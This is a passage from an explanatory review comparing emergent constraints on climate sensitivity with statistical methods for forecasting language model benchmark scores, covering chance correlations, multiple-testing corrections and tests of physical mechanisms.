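Pimpale and colleagues tried both PC-1 and the Chatbot Arena Elo rating as Z. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They chose release date and Elo for their forecasts of agent benchmarks, mainly because both are public. Developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models, and some of these models lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Elo has no ceiling, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models on the site.

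The extra step can go wrong even if the regression from capability to target is perfect. Suppose the trend in release dates implies an index of 0.5 for a future model, so the forecaster predicts an accuracy of 62%. If progress speeds up and the model has an index of 1.5, it will score 82%, 20 points above the forecast. A good record at predicting Y from known scores is therefore only partial evidence for a forecast, because it doesn't test the trend in X.

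Extending one family's compute line to a larger C would avoid the trend in dates, but Pimpale and colleagues warn that it would underestimate future performance, because the line holds the family's recipe fixed while developers keep finding better ones. Forecasts from compute also extend far beyond the data. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), which studies whether larger language models will imitate human research subjects more faithfully, states that its extrapolations assume that the trend with compute continues outside the fitted range and that the relationship between general and specific performance still holds for models orders of magnitude larger than any observed.

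An emergent constraint is like a prediction for a language model whose scores are already known, because observations supply X. The climate equivalent of forecasting a future language model would be to guess the Earth's cloud statistic from a trend and then put the guess into the regression.

### Family effects

A developer planning a large model often has smaller models with the same recipe, which are a better basis for prediction than dates. Fitting a separate compute line for each family requires estimating a slope and an intercept, but most families have only a few sizes. Polo and colleagues reduced the number of unknowns by giving all families the same slopes and each family its own intercept, so a single evaluated model is enough to place a new family.

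Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a full statistical model. They assume that a few hidden skills drive all the benchmark scores, and that each skill follows

skill = family effect + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ log N log D

where N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the three slopes b are common to all families. The family effect covers everything else about the recipe, such as the quality of the data. Cai and colleagues treat it as a random draw from a bell curve. Before anyone tests a family, the bell curve describes how good it might be, and results from its smaller members then narrow the possibilities.

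Two models with the same total compute can have different strengths, which a scaling law can capture if it uses N and D separately. Cai and colleagues fitted four skills to 285 language models and found that mathematics depended more on training data (a slope of 0.77, against 0.43 for parameters), while common sense depended more on parameters (0.84, against 0.38 for data).

A sigmoid links the skills to the average score on each benchmark, with a minimum set by guessing, such as 25% for questions with four options. Actual scores vary around that average according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. To produce a range as well as a single prediction, the model simulates many plausible slopes, family effects and scores, and reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results.

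Cai and colleagues criticise Ruan and colleagues for giving every combination of family and benchmark its own coefficient, which makes estimates unreliable. This is a fair objection to the compute lines fitted separately to each family, but not to the central regression from components to target, which has no family terms. That regression suits finished language models, whose benchmark scores already reflect much of what is special about their training recipes. Before training, those scores don't exist, so a family effect has to account for the differences between recipes.

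### Boundaries instead of averages

All the methods so far predict a typical score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* instead predicts the score that a given amount of compute makes attainable. Many developers further train the same base model in different ways, so dozens of finished models share one value of pre-training compute but have very different scores. Their average partly reflects how many developers did the further training badly, and the single best score may be a fluke. The paper therefore estimates the 98th percentile, the level that only 2% of models with that compute exceed.

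The boundary is another sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + bz)

Here z is the logarithm of the base model's training compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the boundary, L is how far it can rise above that, and a and b set its position and steepness. The curve is fitted with the pinball loss, which places it near the top of the points rather than through the middle, as ordinary least squares would. The penalty is 0.98 times the distance for each point above the curve and 0.02 times the distance for each point below it. A point above the curve is therefore penalized 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, and the total penalty is smallest when about 2% of the points lie above the curve. At 10²⁴ operations, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

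The data from the public leaderboard fall into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and the boundary fitted to each period is tested on models from the next. If many more than 2% of the newer models exceed it, developers have learned to get more from the same compute and the old boundary is out of date. A single regression on all the years could hide this change.

The same study also fitted boundaries to principal components. As in the 2024 work, three components captured about 95% of the variation. But only PC-1 clearly rose with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues had found that PC-2 and PC-3 generally rose too. They had looked within one model family at a time, where the training recipe stays roughly constant. Across many families and styles of further training, differences in recipe may outweigh the effect of compute on the smaller components. If so, compute would be a firm basis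 for forecasting general capability but a much weaker one for forecasting a target that depends heavily on PC-2 or PC-3.

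## Searching many candidate predictors

Both methods start with choosing a predictor, usually from many candidates. A climate model produces dozens of variables, such as temperature, humidity, wind and cloud cover, and a researcher can average each one over any region, season or height. That makes thousands of candidates for X, while the ensemble has only a few dozen members. A researcher who tries all the candidates is almost certain to find one that correlates strongly with ECS, even if none of them has anything to do with it.

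Each candidate is a list of numbers, one per climate model, and so is ECS. A single random list is unlikely to correlate strongly with ECS, but among tens of thousands a few will. An accidental match is less likely when the ensemble has more models, because there are more numbers to match, and more likely when more candidates are searched.

Williamson and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary ensemble in which every climate model is a random-number generator with 100 unrelated output variables, which form 4,950 pairs. They compare ensembles of several sizes, including 5 and 30 models. By the standard test for a correlation, about 19% of the pairs (roughly 930) should have a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with 5 models. With 30 models, there would usually be no pair that strong, but about 24 pairs would still exceed 0.5. Adding variables doesn't change these percentages,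 but it increases the number of pairs and therefore the number of strong chance correlations.

Williamson and Sansom describe a larger experiment of the same kind, with 43 pseudo-models and 10,000 random outputs each. The largest correlation between any two outputs is usually between 0.7 and 0.85, which they consider well above what researchers require of an emergent constraint. But the experiment covers nearly 50 million pairs, while someone looking for a constraint on ECS tests only the 10,000 pairs that include ECS.

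### The largest correlation to expect by chance

A transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher makes it possible to work out the narrower case by hand. It replaces the correlation r with

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If X and Y are unrelated, z roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For 43 models this is 1/√40, or 0.158.

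Let p be the probability that one unrelated predictor exceeds some threshold. The probability that none of m independent predictors exceeds it is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to one half gives the threshold that the best of the m predictors has an even chance of exceeding. For 10,000 predictors, p is about 0.00007, which corresponds to 3.98 standard deviations on a bell curve. The threshold for z is therefore 3.98 × 0.158 = 0.63, which converts back to a correlation of 0.56. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

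| Models | Independent predictors tried | Typical largest chance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 43 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 43 | 10,000 | 0.56 |
| 43 | 50 million (all pairs of 10,000 outputs) | 0.71 |
| 77 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 77 | 10,000 | 0.43 |

Once a search covers many predictors, adding more raises the largest chance correlation only slowly. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) derived a large-sample formula in which the square of this correlation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of predictors. For 10,000 predictors and 43 models, the formula gives a correlation of 0.61, a little above Fisher's figure, but it may be inaccurate for a sample as small as 43.

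Only some published constraints are far stronger than this. The best of the 11 ECS predictors that Schlund and colleagues recomputed had a correlation of 0.64 (an R² of 0.41), and a search through many thousands of unrelated fields could come close to that. Hall and Qu's snow relationship had a correlation of 0.96 across 17 climate models. A search would need hundreds of millions of independent predictors to have a good chance of matching that by accident, so the snow constraint isn't the product of a lucky search, though it could have other flaws.

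These figures assume that the predictors are independent and that the models are too. Real climate fields are correlated, so 10,000 of them amount to fewer independent predictors, which lowers the largest correlation expected by chance. Climate models are also related to one another, which reduces the effective sample size and raises that correlation.

### A search through 41,741 fields

In *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) searched the output of 28 CMIP5 climate models for predictors of ECS. They calculated the average, year-to-year standard deviation and seasonal cycle size of 48 variables for a range of latitude bands, seasons and heights, which gave 41,741 fields. They then correlated each field with ECS and counted the correlations stronger than 0.7.

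To find out how many matches chance would produce, they replaced the ECS values with random numbers and repeated the count, 1,000 times in all. They left the fields unchanged to preserve the complicated correlations among them. If a set of random ECS values matches the temperature of the tropical atmosphere, it will also match the many other tropical fields that vary with that temperature. Chance matches therefore cluster, so a run with many of them is less unusual than it would be if the fields were independent.

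ECS had more strong correlations than random numbers did in 95% of the runs, which suggested that the search had worked, but the test favored ECS because it treated all 28 climate models as independent. Some were close relatives with similar fields and similar ECS. The random numbers gave these relatives unrelated values, so the fields were less likely to correlate strongly with the random numbers than with ECS. Even a small drop in the number of independent models makes strong chance correlations much more common. By the standard test, 41,741 unrelated fields should produce between one and two correlations above 0.7 on average if there are 28 independent models, and about six if there are 24.

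Caldwell and colleagues estimated that their ensemble contained about 24 independent models. With 24 models, random numbers would produce more strong correlations than the real fields did about 5% of the time. They then built a more careful test, which combined related models into a smaller set of independent "meta-models", and repeated it for every reasonable size of that set. Each time, random numbers exceeded the real count more than 5% of the time. They concluded that none of the 41,741 fields predicted ECS better than chance would allow.

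Some fields may still be related to ECS. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a real but moderate correlation would be hidden among the many accidental ones. A blind search could pick out only a very strong correlation, which would mean that a single aspect of today's climate controls most of the differences in future warming. They thought this unlikely in such a complex system.

### Tries that nobody counted

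Caldwell and colleagues knew how many tests they had run, so they could correct for the number. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 41,741 tests, this lowers the p-value threshold to about one in 800,000, and with 28 independent models only a correlation above about 0.78 would pass.

*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle what goes beyond the user's request, provides a small AI example of such corrections. It reports all 36 correlations between nine scores across 16 language models. With so few models, a single correlation tested alone would pass the 5% test if it exceeded about 0.50. With 36 tests, the strongest has to exceed about 0.71 under the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's that limits the chance of even one false positive. Several correlations involving Recovery, one of the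 benchmark's own scores, were not significant after this correction, so the paper advises caution about the moderate ones.

Readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. If a team tries 20 unrelated predictors at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one apparent success. If it then publishes only that one, readers see a single test and have no reason to correct for the other 19. The same thing happens if 20 teams try one predictor each and only the successful team writes a paper, even though no team has done anything wrong. A scientist told Williamson and Sansom by email that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate".

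Williamson and colleagues also describe less obvious ways of searching, known as p-hacking. A researcher can stop collecting data as soon as the p-value is low, switch to a one-sided test, or change the time scale. Rainfall, for example, can be measured over anything from a short downpour to decades. Each choice adds another test, but the tests share most of their data, so even a researcher who recorded them all would struggle to say how many independent tests they amount to. In 2020, Bretherton and Caldwell proposed increasing the unexplained variance of every emergent constraint by some factor to compensate for overconfidence. This is sensible, but researchers have to choose the factor by judgement because there is no record of failed attempts from which to calculate it.

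### What a search is good for

Some real connections are hard to guess in advance. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, affects the weather in distant regions months later, and forecasters use such links to make seasonal predictions. Williamson and colleagues argue that emergent constraints could likewise connect parts of the climate that nobody would think to compare, and that data mining may be the only way to find them. Researchers would then have to establish the physical process, which might take years and require new output from the climate models. Caldwell and colleagues also saw their list of strong correlations as a good starting point. Most of the best predictors on it concerned the Southern Ocean, so that region may be a good place to look.

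A wide search can return mostly false constraints, even when each one passes a test at 90% confidence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are real and the search finds all 10. A tenth of the other 990 will also pass by chance, so the search reports 109 constraints, of which 99, or about nine in ten, are false. Williamson and colleagues suggest, speaking loosely, that about one in ten constraints mined at 90% confidence would be invalid, which is much too optimistic for a wide search. The 90% is how often an unrelated predictor fails the test, but the share of false discoveries also depends on how rare the real ones are.

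Williamson and Sansom are stricter. They developed a method that widens the predicted range of ECS when confidence in a constraint is low, but they oppose using it for constraints that come only from data mining. The method's central estimate still follows the observation, however low the confidence, so a false relationship would move the estimate of ECS to a wrong value and only widen the error bars around it.

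A correlation found by data mining can justify a new investigation, but not a new estimate of ECS. Caldwell and colleagues accept an ordinary significance test when a physical explanation led the researcher to try that predictor. If the explanation came after the correlation, the same p-value is much weaker evidence, because the researcher would probably have looked for an explanation of whichever predictor had the strongest correlation.

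### Using many predictors at once

Another option is to regress on many predictors together instead of searching for a single best one. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) recommend this in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, with the regression judged by how well it predicts data not used in the fit. They compare the continuing search for constraints to testing many hypotheses at once. They add that requiring a plausible mechanism only partly protects against accidental correlations, because in a system as interconnected as the climate, many of these will have some real science behind them.

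With many predictors, ordinary least squares fits the noise as well as the signal. Regularized regression adds a penalty for large weights. The version that Nowack and Watson-Parris favour, ridge regression, chooses the weights b to minimize

sum of squared residuals + k × sum of squared weights

where k sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with five imaginary climate models, the ordinary slope is 8/10, or 0.8. A penalty with k = 2.5 changes this to 8/12.5, or 0.64. With many overlapping predictors, the penalty spreads the weight among them and prevents any one from getting a huge weight because of a few lucky points. Researchers usually choose k by fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest.

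A few dozen climate models provide too little data for searching many candidate predictors, so controlling-factor analysis takes its data from within each model. Ceppi and Nowack's 2021 study of clouds is the main example. For each point on the globe, they used monthly data to predict how much clouds alter the flow of sunlight and heat. Their predictors were conditions such as surface temperature across a surrounding region spanning 105 degrees of longitude and 55 degrees of latitude. They fitted a separate regression to each climate model's simulation of the recent past, and others to observations.

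Ceppi and Nowack then tested whether relationships learned from month-to-month changes still held in a much warmer climate. They used each climate model's regression to predict that model's cloud feedback from its own temperatures and other conditions after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Across 52 climate models, the predicted and actual feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87. Unlike in an emergent constraint, they used the future response only to test the relationship, not to fit it. Finally, they combined four regressions based on observations with the future conditions from all 52 climate models. This gave 208 estimates of the real cloud feedback, to which they added the prediction error from the test.

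Controlling-factor analysis is an improvement, but researchers still have to make some choices. Ceppi and Nowack used five kinds of predictor to explain past clouds and only two for the final constraint. In a related study of water vapour in the stratosphere, the method predicted large changes well only with the logarithm of the target, though there was a good physical reason to use it. If researchers chose whichever version scored best on the future simulations, those simulations would no longer be an independent test. The method also takes future temperatures and other conditions from the climate models, so it cannot correct an error that all the models share.

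Regularization alone does not make a good fit trustworthy either. Fan and colleagues give an example from genetics with 90 people and 47,292 candidate predictors of one gene's activity. A regularized method called the LASSO selected 25 of them, and the fitted values from a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the data. Fan and colleagues argue that this correlation should be compared with the highest that any 25 of the 47,292 predictors could achieve by chance, which is far higher than the highest that any single predictor could achieve by chance.

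### Choices in capability prediction

Observational scaling laws draw on far fewer predictors. Ruan and colleagues used eight benchmarks and 77 language models. With that many models, the largest chance correlation among even 20 unrelated predictors would typically be only 0.24. Correlations between benchmarks are usually much stronger than that, so chance is a poor explanation for them. A common cause, such as general improvement with scale, is a more serious concern.

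An analyst can still search by trying different versions of the analysis. They have to decide how many principal components to keep, which language models to include, where to divide weak models from strong ones, which benchmarks to leave out and what curve to fit. Four possible numbers of components and two options for each of the other decisions make 64 analyses of the same data. Most would give similar answers, so they amount to far fewer than 64 independent tries. But on the two agent tests, the held-out group had only one or two language models, so an analyst could easily find a version of the analysis that predicted them well.

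Ruan and colleagues made several such choices. They compared using one to four components and kept three, partly because three best predicted the held-out models. This let the test data influence the method, although their other reason, the share of benchmark variation that three components capture, doesn't depend on the test data. By default, they fitted the curve to the 47 language models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested it on the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute and left out the GSM8K benchmark.

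The changes for arithmetic made the prediction harder, although they look suspicious on a list. With the default cutoff, many language models in the fit were already close to perfect at arithmetic, which left little to predict. Ruan and colleagues also published the results for the default cutoff, where the components still predicted better than compute did. They then varied the cutoff so that the held-out share ranged from 60% to 5%. For the supposedly emergent abilities, three components had a lower overall error than compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons, which suggests that the result did not depend on one lucky cutoff.

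The most useful safeguard within a study is to apply one fixed set of rules, or pipeline, to every target. Ruan and colleagues mostly did this, using three components and the same form of curve throughout. They also calculated the components and filled in missing scores using only the language models in the fit, so the held-out models could not affect the predictor. With a fixed pipeline, a reader can estimate the number of tries by counting the targets.

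Where the rules did vary, an analyst could borrow the random-number test from Caldwell and colleagues. The analyst would replace the target scores with random ones, repeat the whole analysis with all its options, and record how well the best version does. The random scores would need to be similar within each model family, or the test would again wrongly treat related models as independent.

Preregistration protects against unreported choices. Ruan and colleagues could not have adjusted their preregistered equations to suit language models released later. But authors still have to report how every registered equation performed, because if they publicise only the successes, readers again cannot tell how many attempts there were.

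## Asking for a physical mechanism

Modelling groups tune their climate models so that the simulated planet reflects about as much sunlight as the real one. If a model has too little cloud over warm oceans, it needs too much over cold ones to make up the total. Across an ensemble, this tuning can produce correlations between clouds in distant regions, so a predictor based on one region can correlate with ECS because of clouds in the other. There is no reason to expect the real climate to follow a relationship that came from tuning.

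In 2010, Trenberth and Fasullo proposed a constraint based on the southern hemisphere's energy balance, meaning the sunlight it absorbs minus the heat it emits. Across 13 CMIP3 models, this balance had a correlation of −0.73 with equilibrium climate sensitivity. Their explanation was sensible, since most of the models had too little cloud over the Southern Ocean, which left room for cloud to increase there and limit the warming. But in 2015, Grise and colleagues found that the correlation came as much from subtropical clouds as from the Southern Ocean. In *Evaluating Emergent Constraints for Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017) think that tuning probably linked the two regions.

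A correlation across climate models can come from luck, tuning, shared code or a physical process. Only a physical process gives reason to expect the Earth to lie near the fitted line, and only if it works in the real climate as it does in the models. Climate scientists call this process the mechanism of the constraint.

### From proposed to confirmed

In *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change* (2019), Hall, Cox and colleagues sort emergent constraints into proposed and confirmed. A proposed constraint has a strong correlation but no strong explanation. A confirmed one also has evidence that a mechanism in the climate models produces the correlation. Confirmation is a matter of degree, and they doubt anyone can ever complete it.

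Hall and colleagues' example of a proposed constraint involves tropical rain. Many climate models simulate a spurious second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific, and models with more rain there tend to have a lower ECS. The correlation is −0.64 across 44 models, but rain and ECS each depend on many processes and have no obvious connection. Hall and colleagues still want researchers to publish such correlations, because that encourages others to look for a connection.

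A constraint begins to gain credibility when someone offers a plausible mechanism. For example, climate models in which high-latitude clouds brighten more during warm spells today also show more brightening under long-term warming. Warmth turns ice particles in the clouds into liquid droplets, which are usually smaller and fall out as rain less easily, so the clouds reflect more sunlight. When researchers first proposed this constraint, nobody had shown that this process occurred in the models, but it fitted what was already known about clouds.

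Verifying the mechanism provides stronger evidence. Researchers can trace each step in the climate models' output, as they later did for these clouds and for snow, or derive the relationship from simplified equations. Verification is easiest when X and Y measure the same process on different time scales, and hardest for a target like ECS, which combines every feedback.

An out-of-sample test can support a constraint even if nobody knows the mechanism. If a relationship found in one ensemble also appears in another, it is less likely to be due to chance. Hall and colleagues admit that the test is never fully independent, because new climate models descend from old ones, but they treat failure as a strong sign that a constraint cannot be confirmed. Capability forecasters can run such tests on each new language model, even without knowing why benchmark scores rise together.

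Constraints can also be downgraded if later work finds a flaw in the evidence. Hall and colleagues add that when two constraints on the same target contradict each other, neither counts as confirmed. By that rule, the constraints that put ECS at 2.8 °C and at 4 °C are both unconfirmed, however good their explanations are.

### Deriving a predictor from an energy balance

Researchers have less room to invent an explanation afterwards if they derive the predictor from physics before looking at the ensemble. The best-known example is Ψ, the measure of temperature variability that Cox and colleagues used to estimate an ECS of 2.8 °C. Its derivation treats the atmosphere and upper ocean as one box with a single temperature:

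C dT/dt = Q(t) − λT

T is the departure of global temperature from normal, and C is the heat needed to warm the box by one degree. Q(t) is the extra heating at time t, and λ means the same as in the Charney panel's arithmetic. Klaus Hasselmann introduced this model of climate variability in 1976.

With Q₂ₓ as the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, the panel's formula for the final warming becomes

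ECS = Q₂ₓ / λ

The derivation then considers year-to-year variation in a climate with constant carbon dioxide, where weather supplies the heating, Q. It assumes that Q is white noise, which means it averages zero and its value at one moment doesn't help predict its value at the next. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation, σ_Q.

After a random push, the temperature decays back towards normal in proportion to e^(−λt/C). With time in years, the correlation between the temperature now and a year later is therefore

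α = e^(−λ/C), so −ln α = λ/C

The noise adds variance to the temperature at a rate of σ_Q²/C² per year. The loss of heat removes variance at a rate of 2λ/C times the variance already there, σ². The two rates balance when

σ² = σ_Q² / (2λC)

Dividing this by −ln α cancels C and leaves σ_Q²/(2λ²). The square root is Ψ:

Ψ = σ / √(−ln α) = σ_Q / (√2 λ)

Finally, replacing λ in the formula for ECS gives

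ECS = √2 (Q₂ₓ / σ_Q) Ψ

The cancellation explains why Cox and colleagues combined two statistics. A planet's temperature can fluctuate a lot because it sheds little extra heat as it warms, or because its upper ocean is shallow and heats up easily. The standard deviation alone can't distinguish these causes, and the year-to-year correlation corrects for heat capacity.

Physicists have long used relationships of this kind, called fluctuation-dissipation relations, to predict how a system will respond to a push by observing how it fluctuates when left alone. In their 2020 review, Williamson and colleagues trace the idea to Einstein's work on the jittering of small particles in a fluid, and date the first proposal to use it for climate to 1975.

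The formula gives a straight line through the origin, but the line fitted to the CMIP5 models crosses the vertical axis at 1.23 °C. The formula's constant is also too small. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) found in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* that the ECS of full climate models is about twice what the one-box formula gives, so they recommend taking the constant from the ensemble. The theory explains why Ψ should rise with ECS, but it can't replace the regression.

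### The dispute over the assumptions

In 2018, three groups published objections to the constraint, and Cox and colleagues replied. In 2024, Williamson and colleagues, who include all the constraint's original authors, revisited the dispute and retested the assumptions.

Rypdal and colleagues questioned whether one box is enough. The real ocean has deep water that warms much more slowly than the surface. A two-box model adds a term for the heat that passes down to it:

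C dT/dt = Q(t) − λT − γ(T − T_deep)

Here γ is the heat flow into the deep ocean for each degree the surface is warmer than the deep ocean. When researchers fit this model to full climate models, it typically has a fast response of about 4 years and a slow one of about 200 years.

The deep ocean's temperature hardly changes over a few years, so during a short fluctuation T_deep stays near zero and the surface loses heat at a rate of λ + γ per degree instead of λ. Year-to-year variability therefore mostly measures λ + γ, while ECS depends on λ alone. Suppose that γ is 0.7 and doubling carbon dioxide traps 4 watts per square metre. Reducing λ from 2 to 1 doubles ECS from 2 to 4 °C but raises Ψ by only about 59%. Halving λ again doubles ECS to 8 °C but raises Ψ by only about 42%, so variability distinguishes less sharply between high sensitivities than between low ones.

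Cox and colleagues replied that Ψ depends mainly on processes lasting a few years, which the one-box model represents well. They also showed mathematically that the relationship between Ψ and ECS remains nearly linear in the two-box model. This is a good defence of the correlation across existing climate models. Adding the deep ocean also improves the theory, since the ECS of full models is then only about 1.3 times the formula's value.

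Another assumption is that subtracting a trend from each 55-year window leaves only random fluctuations. Brown and colleagues, and Po-Chedley and colleagues, showed that traces of volcanic eruptions and other outside influences also remain. Better methods of removing them slightly weakened the relationship. Cox and colleagues accepted this but argued that the leftover influences help. If every climate model is subject to the same influences, the more sensitive models respond more, so their responses also rank the models by sensitivity.

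That reply preserves the correlation but weakens the mechanism somewhat, because the Earth must then have received the same external forcing as the models. If the simulated eruptions were too strong, each climate model would have too high a Ψ for its ECS, and the Earth's measured Ψ would give too low an estimate of ECS. But the relationship does not depend on external forcing. In control runs, which have none, the correlation across 15 CMIP5 models was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.66 in simulations of the historical period. Williamson and colleagues also fitted a one-box model to each full model and drove it with random noise, repeating the experiment 250 times. The correlation in the full CMIP5 models was towards the upper end of the range that the one-box models produced.

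The remaining assumption is that Q₂ₓ and σ_Q vary little between climate models and are unrelated to ECS. Otherwise a model could have a high Ψ because its weather is noisy. The assumption held in CMIP5, where the correlation between σ_Q and ECS was only −0.09, but it failed in CMIP6. Williamson and colleagues know of no way to observe σ_Q directly on the real Earth, so they could not correct the constraint for it.

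### Testing which feedback carries the correlation

Most proposed constraints are supported only by an account of which process should matter, without an equation. Caldwell, who also led the 2014 search through 41,741 fields, worked with Zelinka and Klein on a way to test such accounts. They examined 19 published predictors of ECS and asked which feedback produced each correlation.

The total λ is a sum of separate feedbacks, such as those from water vapour, snow and the change of temperature with height. Clouds contribute two, one through the sunlight they reflect (the shortwave cloud feedback) and one through the heat they trap (the longwave cloud feedback). Caldwell and colleagues approximated each climate model's ECS as the ensemble average plus a contribution T_j from each feedback and one from the forcing, the initial heating due to carbon dioxide. The correlation between a predictor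 and ECS then splits in the same way:

corr(X, ECS) = Σ w_j corr(X, T_j), where w_j = σ(T_j) / σ(ECS)

The weight w_j is how much that contribution varies between climate models, relative to how much ECS varies. A predictor can therefore correlate strongly with a feedback that adds little to its correlation with ECS, if the models hardly differ in that feedback. The table shows the result for three predictors in CMIP5, with signs chosen so that a positive correlation means a higher ECS.

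| Predictor | From clouds | From forcing | From everything else | Correlation with ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low-cloud reflection to sea temperature | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Large-scale part of lower-tropospheric mixing | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Southern edge of the Hadley circulation | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Caldwell and colleagues required the largest contribution to be the one that the proposed mechanism involved, and they generally wanted it to be at least twice as large as any other. They also split the contributions by location to see whether the correlation came from the region the mechanism implied. Where possible, they checked that the predictor worked in both CMIP3 and CMIP5. Only four of the 19 proposed constraints passed.

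| Verdict | Predictors |
|---|---|
| Credible (4) | Large-scale mixing; shallowness of tropical low clouds; seasonal change in marine low cloud; response of low-cloud reflection to sea temperature |
| Not credible (6) | Seasonal cycle of temperature; southern hemisphere energy balance; humidity in two tropical zones (two predictors); small-scale mixing; both kinds of mixing combined |
| Uncertain (3) | Southern edge of the Hadley circulation; response of subtropical cloud cover to sea temperature; Ψ |
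| No testable mechanism (6) | Two measures of cloud contrast between warm and cold regions; two measures of error in present-day clouds; error in humidity; the double rain belt |

Caldwell and colleagues questioned some predictors even though their correlations with ECS were strong or had persisted across model generations. The combined mixing predictor had a correlation of 0.65 in CMIP5, compared with 0.40 for its large-scale part alone. But most of the small-scale part's correlation came from something other than the shortwave cloud feedback that was supposed to explain it, so they rejected the combination and kept the weaker large-scale predictor. The contrast in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes, first proposed for CMIP3, still had a correlation of −0.60 in CMIP5. Its author had suggested that clouds would respond to warming as they respond to the warmer water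 nearer the equator today. Caldwell and colleagues doubted this because winds also control where clouds form.

The four predictors rated "credible" are less secure than that word suggests. Caldwell and colleagues had first planned to use only climate models that passed a check on the accuracy of their feedback calculations. In that smaller group, the shallowness of low clouds had a correlation of 0.05 with ECS. The correlation rose to 0.38 when they included all the models, and the predictor was rated credible. Including all the models also weakened the correlation for another predictor, the response of subtropical cloud cover to sea temperature, from −0.63 to −0.29, and that predictor was rated uncertain.

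Judging whether a correlation came from the expected region also took some discretion. The Hadley predictor's correlation came more from other places than from the southern latitudes named in its explanation, which counted against it. The correlation for large-scale mixing came more from the western Pacific than from the eastern Pacific and Atlantic, where researchers measure the mixing. It still passed, partly because its explanation did not specify where the clouds should change.

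### Why so many predictors track the same clouds

Caldwell and colleagues also compared the 19 predictors with one another and found 64 pairs with a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about 15. Ψ had a correlation of 0.8 with the seasonal change in marine low cloud across the 13 climate models that had values for both, though nobody had proposed Ψ as a measure of clouds. Most of Ψ's correlation with ECS also came through the shortwave cloud feedback.

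The reason is that climate models disagree widely about clouds. In CMIP5, the weight for clouds was 1.22, compared with 0.62 for forcing and 0.43 for water vapour and the temperature profile together. A weight above 1 means the cloud contribution varies more than ECS, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Because clouds dominate, a predictor is unlikely to correlate strongly with ECS unless it also correlates strongly with cloud feedback.

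This makes the decomposition better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. If a predictor correlates with ECS purely by luck, its correlation will on average divide between the feedbacks in the same proportions as the variation in ECS does, so most of it will come from clouds. If someone then invents an explanation involving low clouds, the predictor will probably pass the test for the right feedback. Splitting the correlation by location helps only a little, because the models also differ most in particular places. For all the predictors that Caldwell and colleagues mapped, the cloud contribution came largely from the same regions, especially the tropical Pacific.

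The physical mechanism also affects how to count the evidence. All four credible constraints point to an ECS above the CMIP5 average, and only climate models with an ECS above 3.4 °C match the observed large-scale mixing. But all four concern tropical low clouds, and three are significantly correlated with one another. They might measure one process repeatedly or several processes that affect the same clouds. Caldwell and colleagues could not tell which, so they did not combine the constraints into an estimate.

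### Changing the settings of one climate model

An experiment on one climate model can test a mechanism more directly than a correlation across finished models can. Researchers change some of the model's uncertain settings and calculate X and Y for each version. Changing a setting that affects the proposed mechanism should move the model along the regression line. Williamson and colleagues' review suggests that Y should stay the same if the setting is unrelated to the mechanism.

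The mechanism behind the mixing constraint has had the most attention. The proposed explanation is that the same amount of mixing dries out low clouds faster in warmer air. Water vapour near the sea surface increases by about 7 or 8% per degree of warming. Global rainfall increases by only about 2% per degree because it has to balance evaporation, but this limit does not apply to shallow mixing, which produces little rain. Caldwell and colleagues point out that nobody had proved that the rate of mixing stays the same as the climate warms.

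Kamae and colleagues tested the constraint in 2016 with an ensemble that varied both the settings and some of the formulas. The combined mixing predictor accounted for differences in low-cloud feedback, as the proposed mechanism implies, but not for differences in ECS. Mixing may therefore affect low clouds in the expected way while other feedbacks hide its effect on total warming. Williamson and colleagues conclude from this study, one by Wagman and Jackson (2018) and one by Zhao and colleagues (2016) that the mechanism may not be valid and that the relationship with ECS appears only with certain convection formulas. Wagman and Jackson also cast doubt on the humidity predictors that Caldwell and colleagues had rejected for other reasons.

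These results weaken the mixing constraint but do not refute it. Even if the relationship depends on the convection formula, it could still hold for the Earth, provided that real convection behaves like the formulas that produce the relationship. The correlation across CMIP models cannot show whether it does, so the constraint would need separate evidence about convection.

Experiments on one climate model can also mislead, as the HadCM3 example showed. In 2010, Yokohata and colleagues compared ensembles built from a British and a Japanese model. Some strong correlations in the British ensemble were missing from the Japanese one, and the differences in ECS arose in different ways. If developers chose one setting to balance another, changing it alone can also produce an unrealistic climate. Repeating the experiment in several models would be more convincing, but few groups do so because it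 takes so much computing.

### How much an explanation is worth

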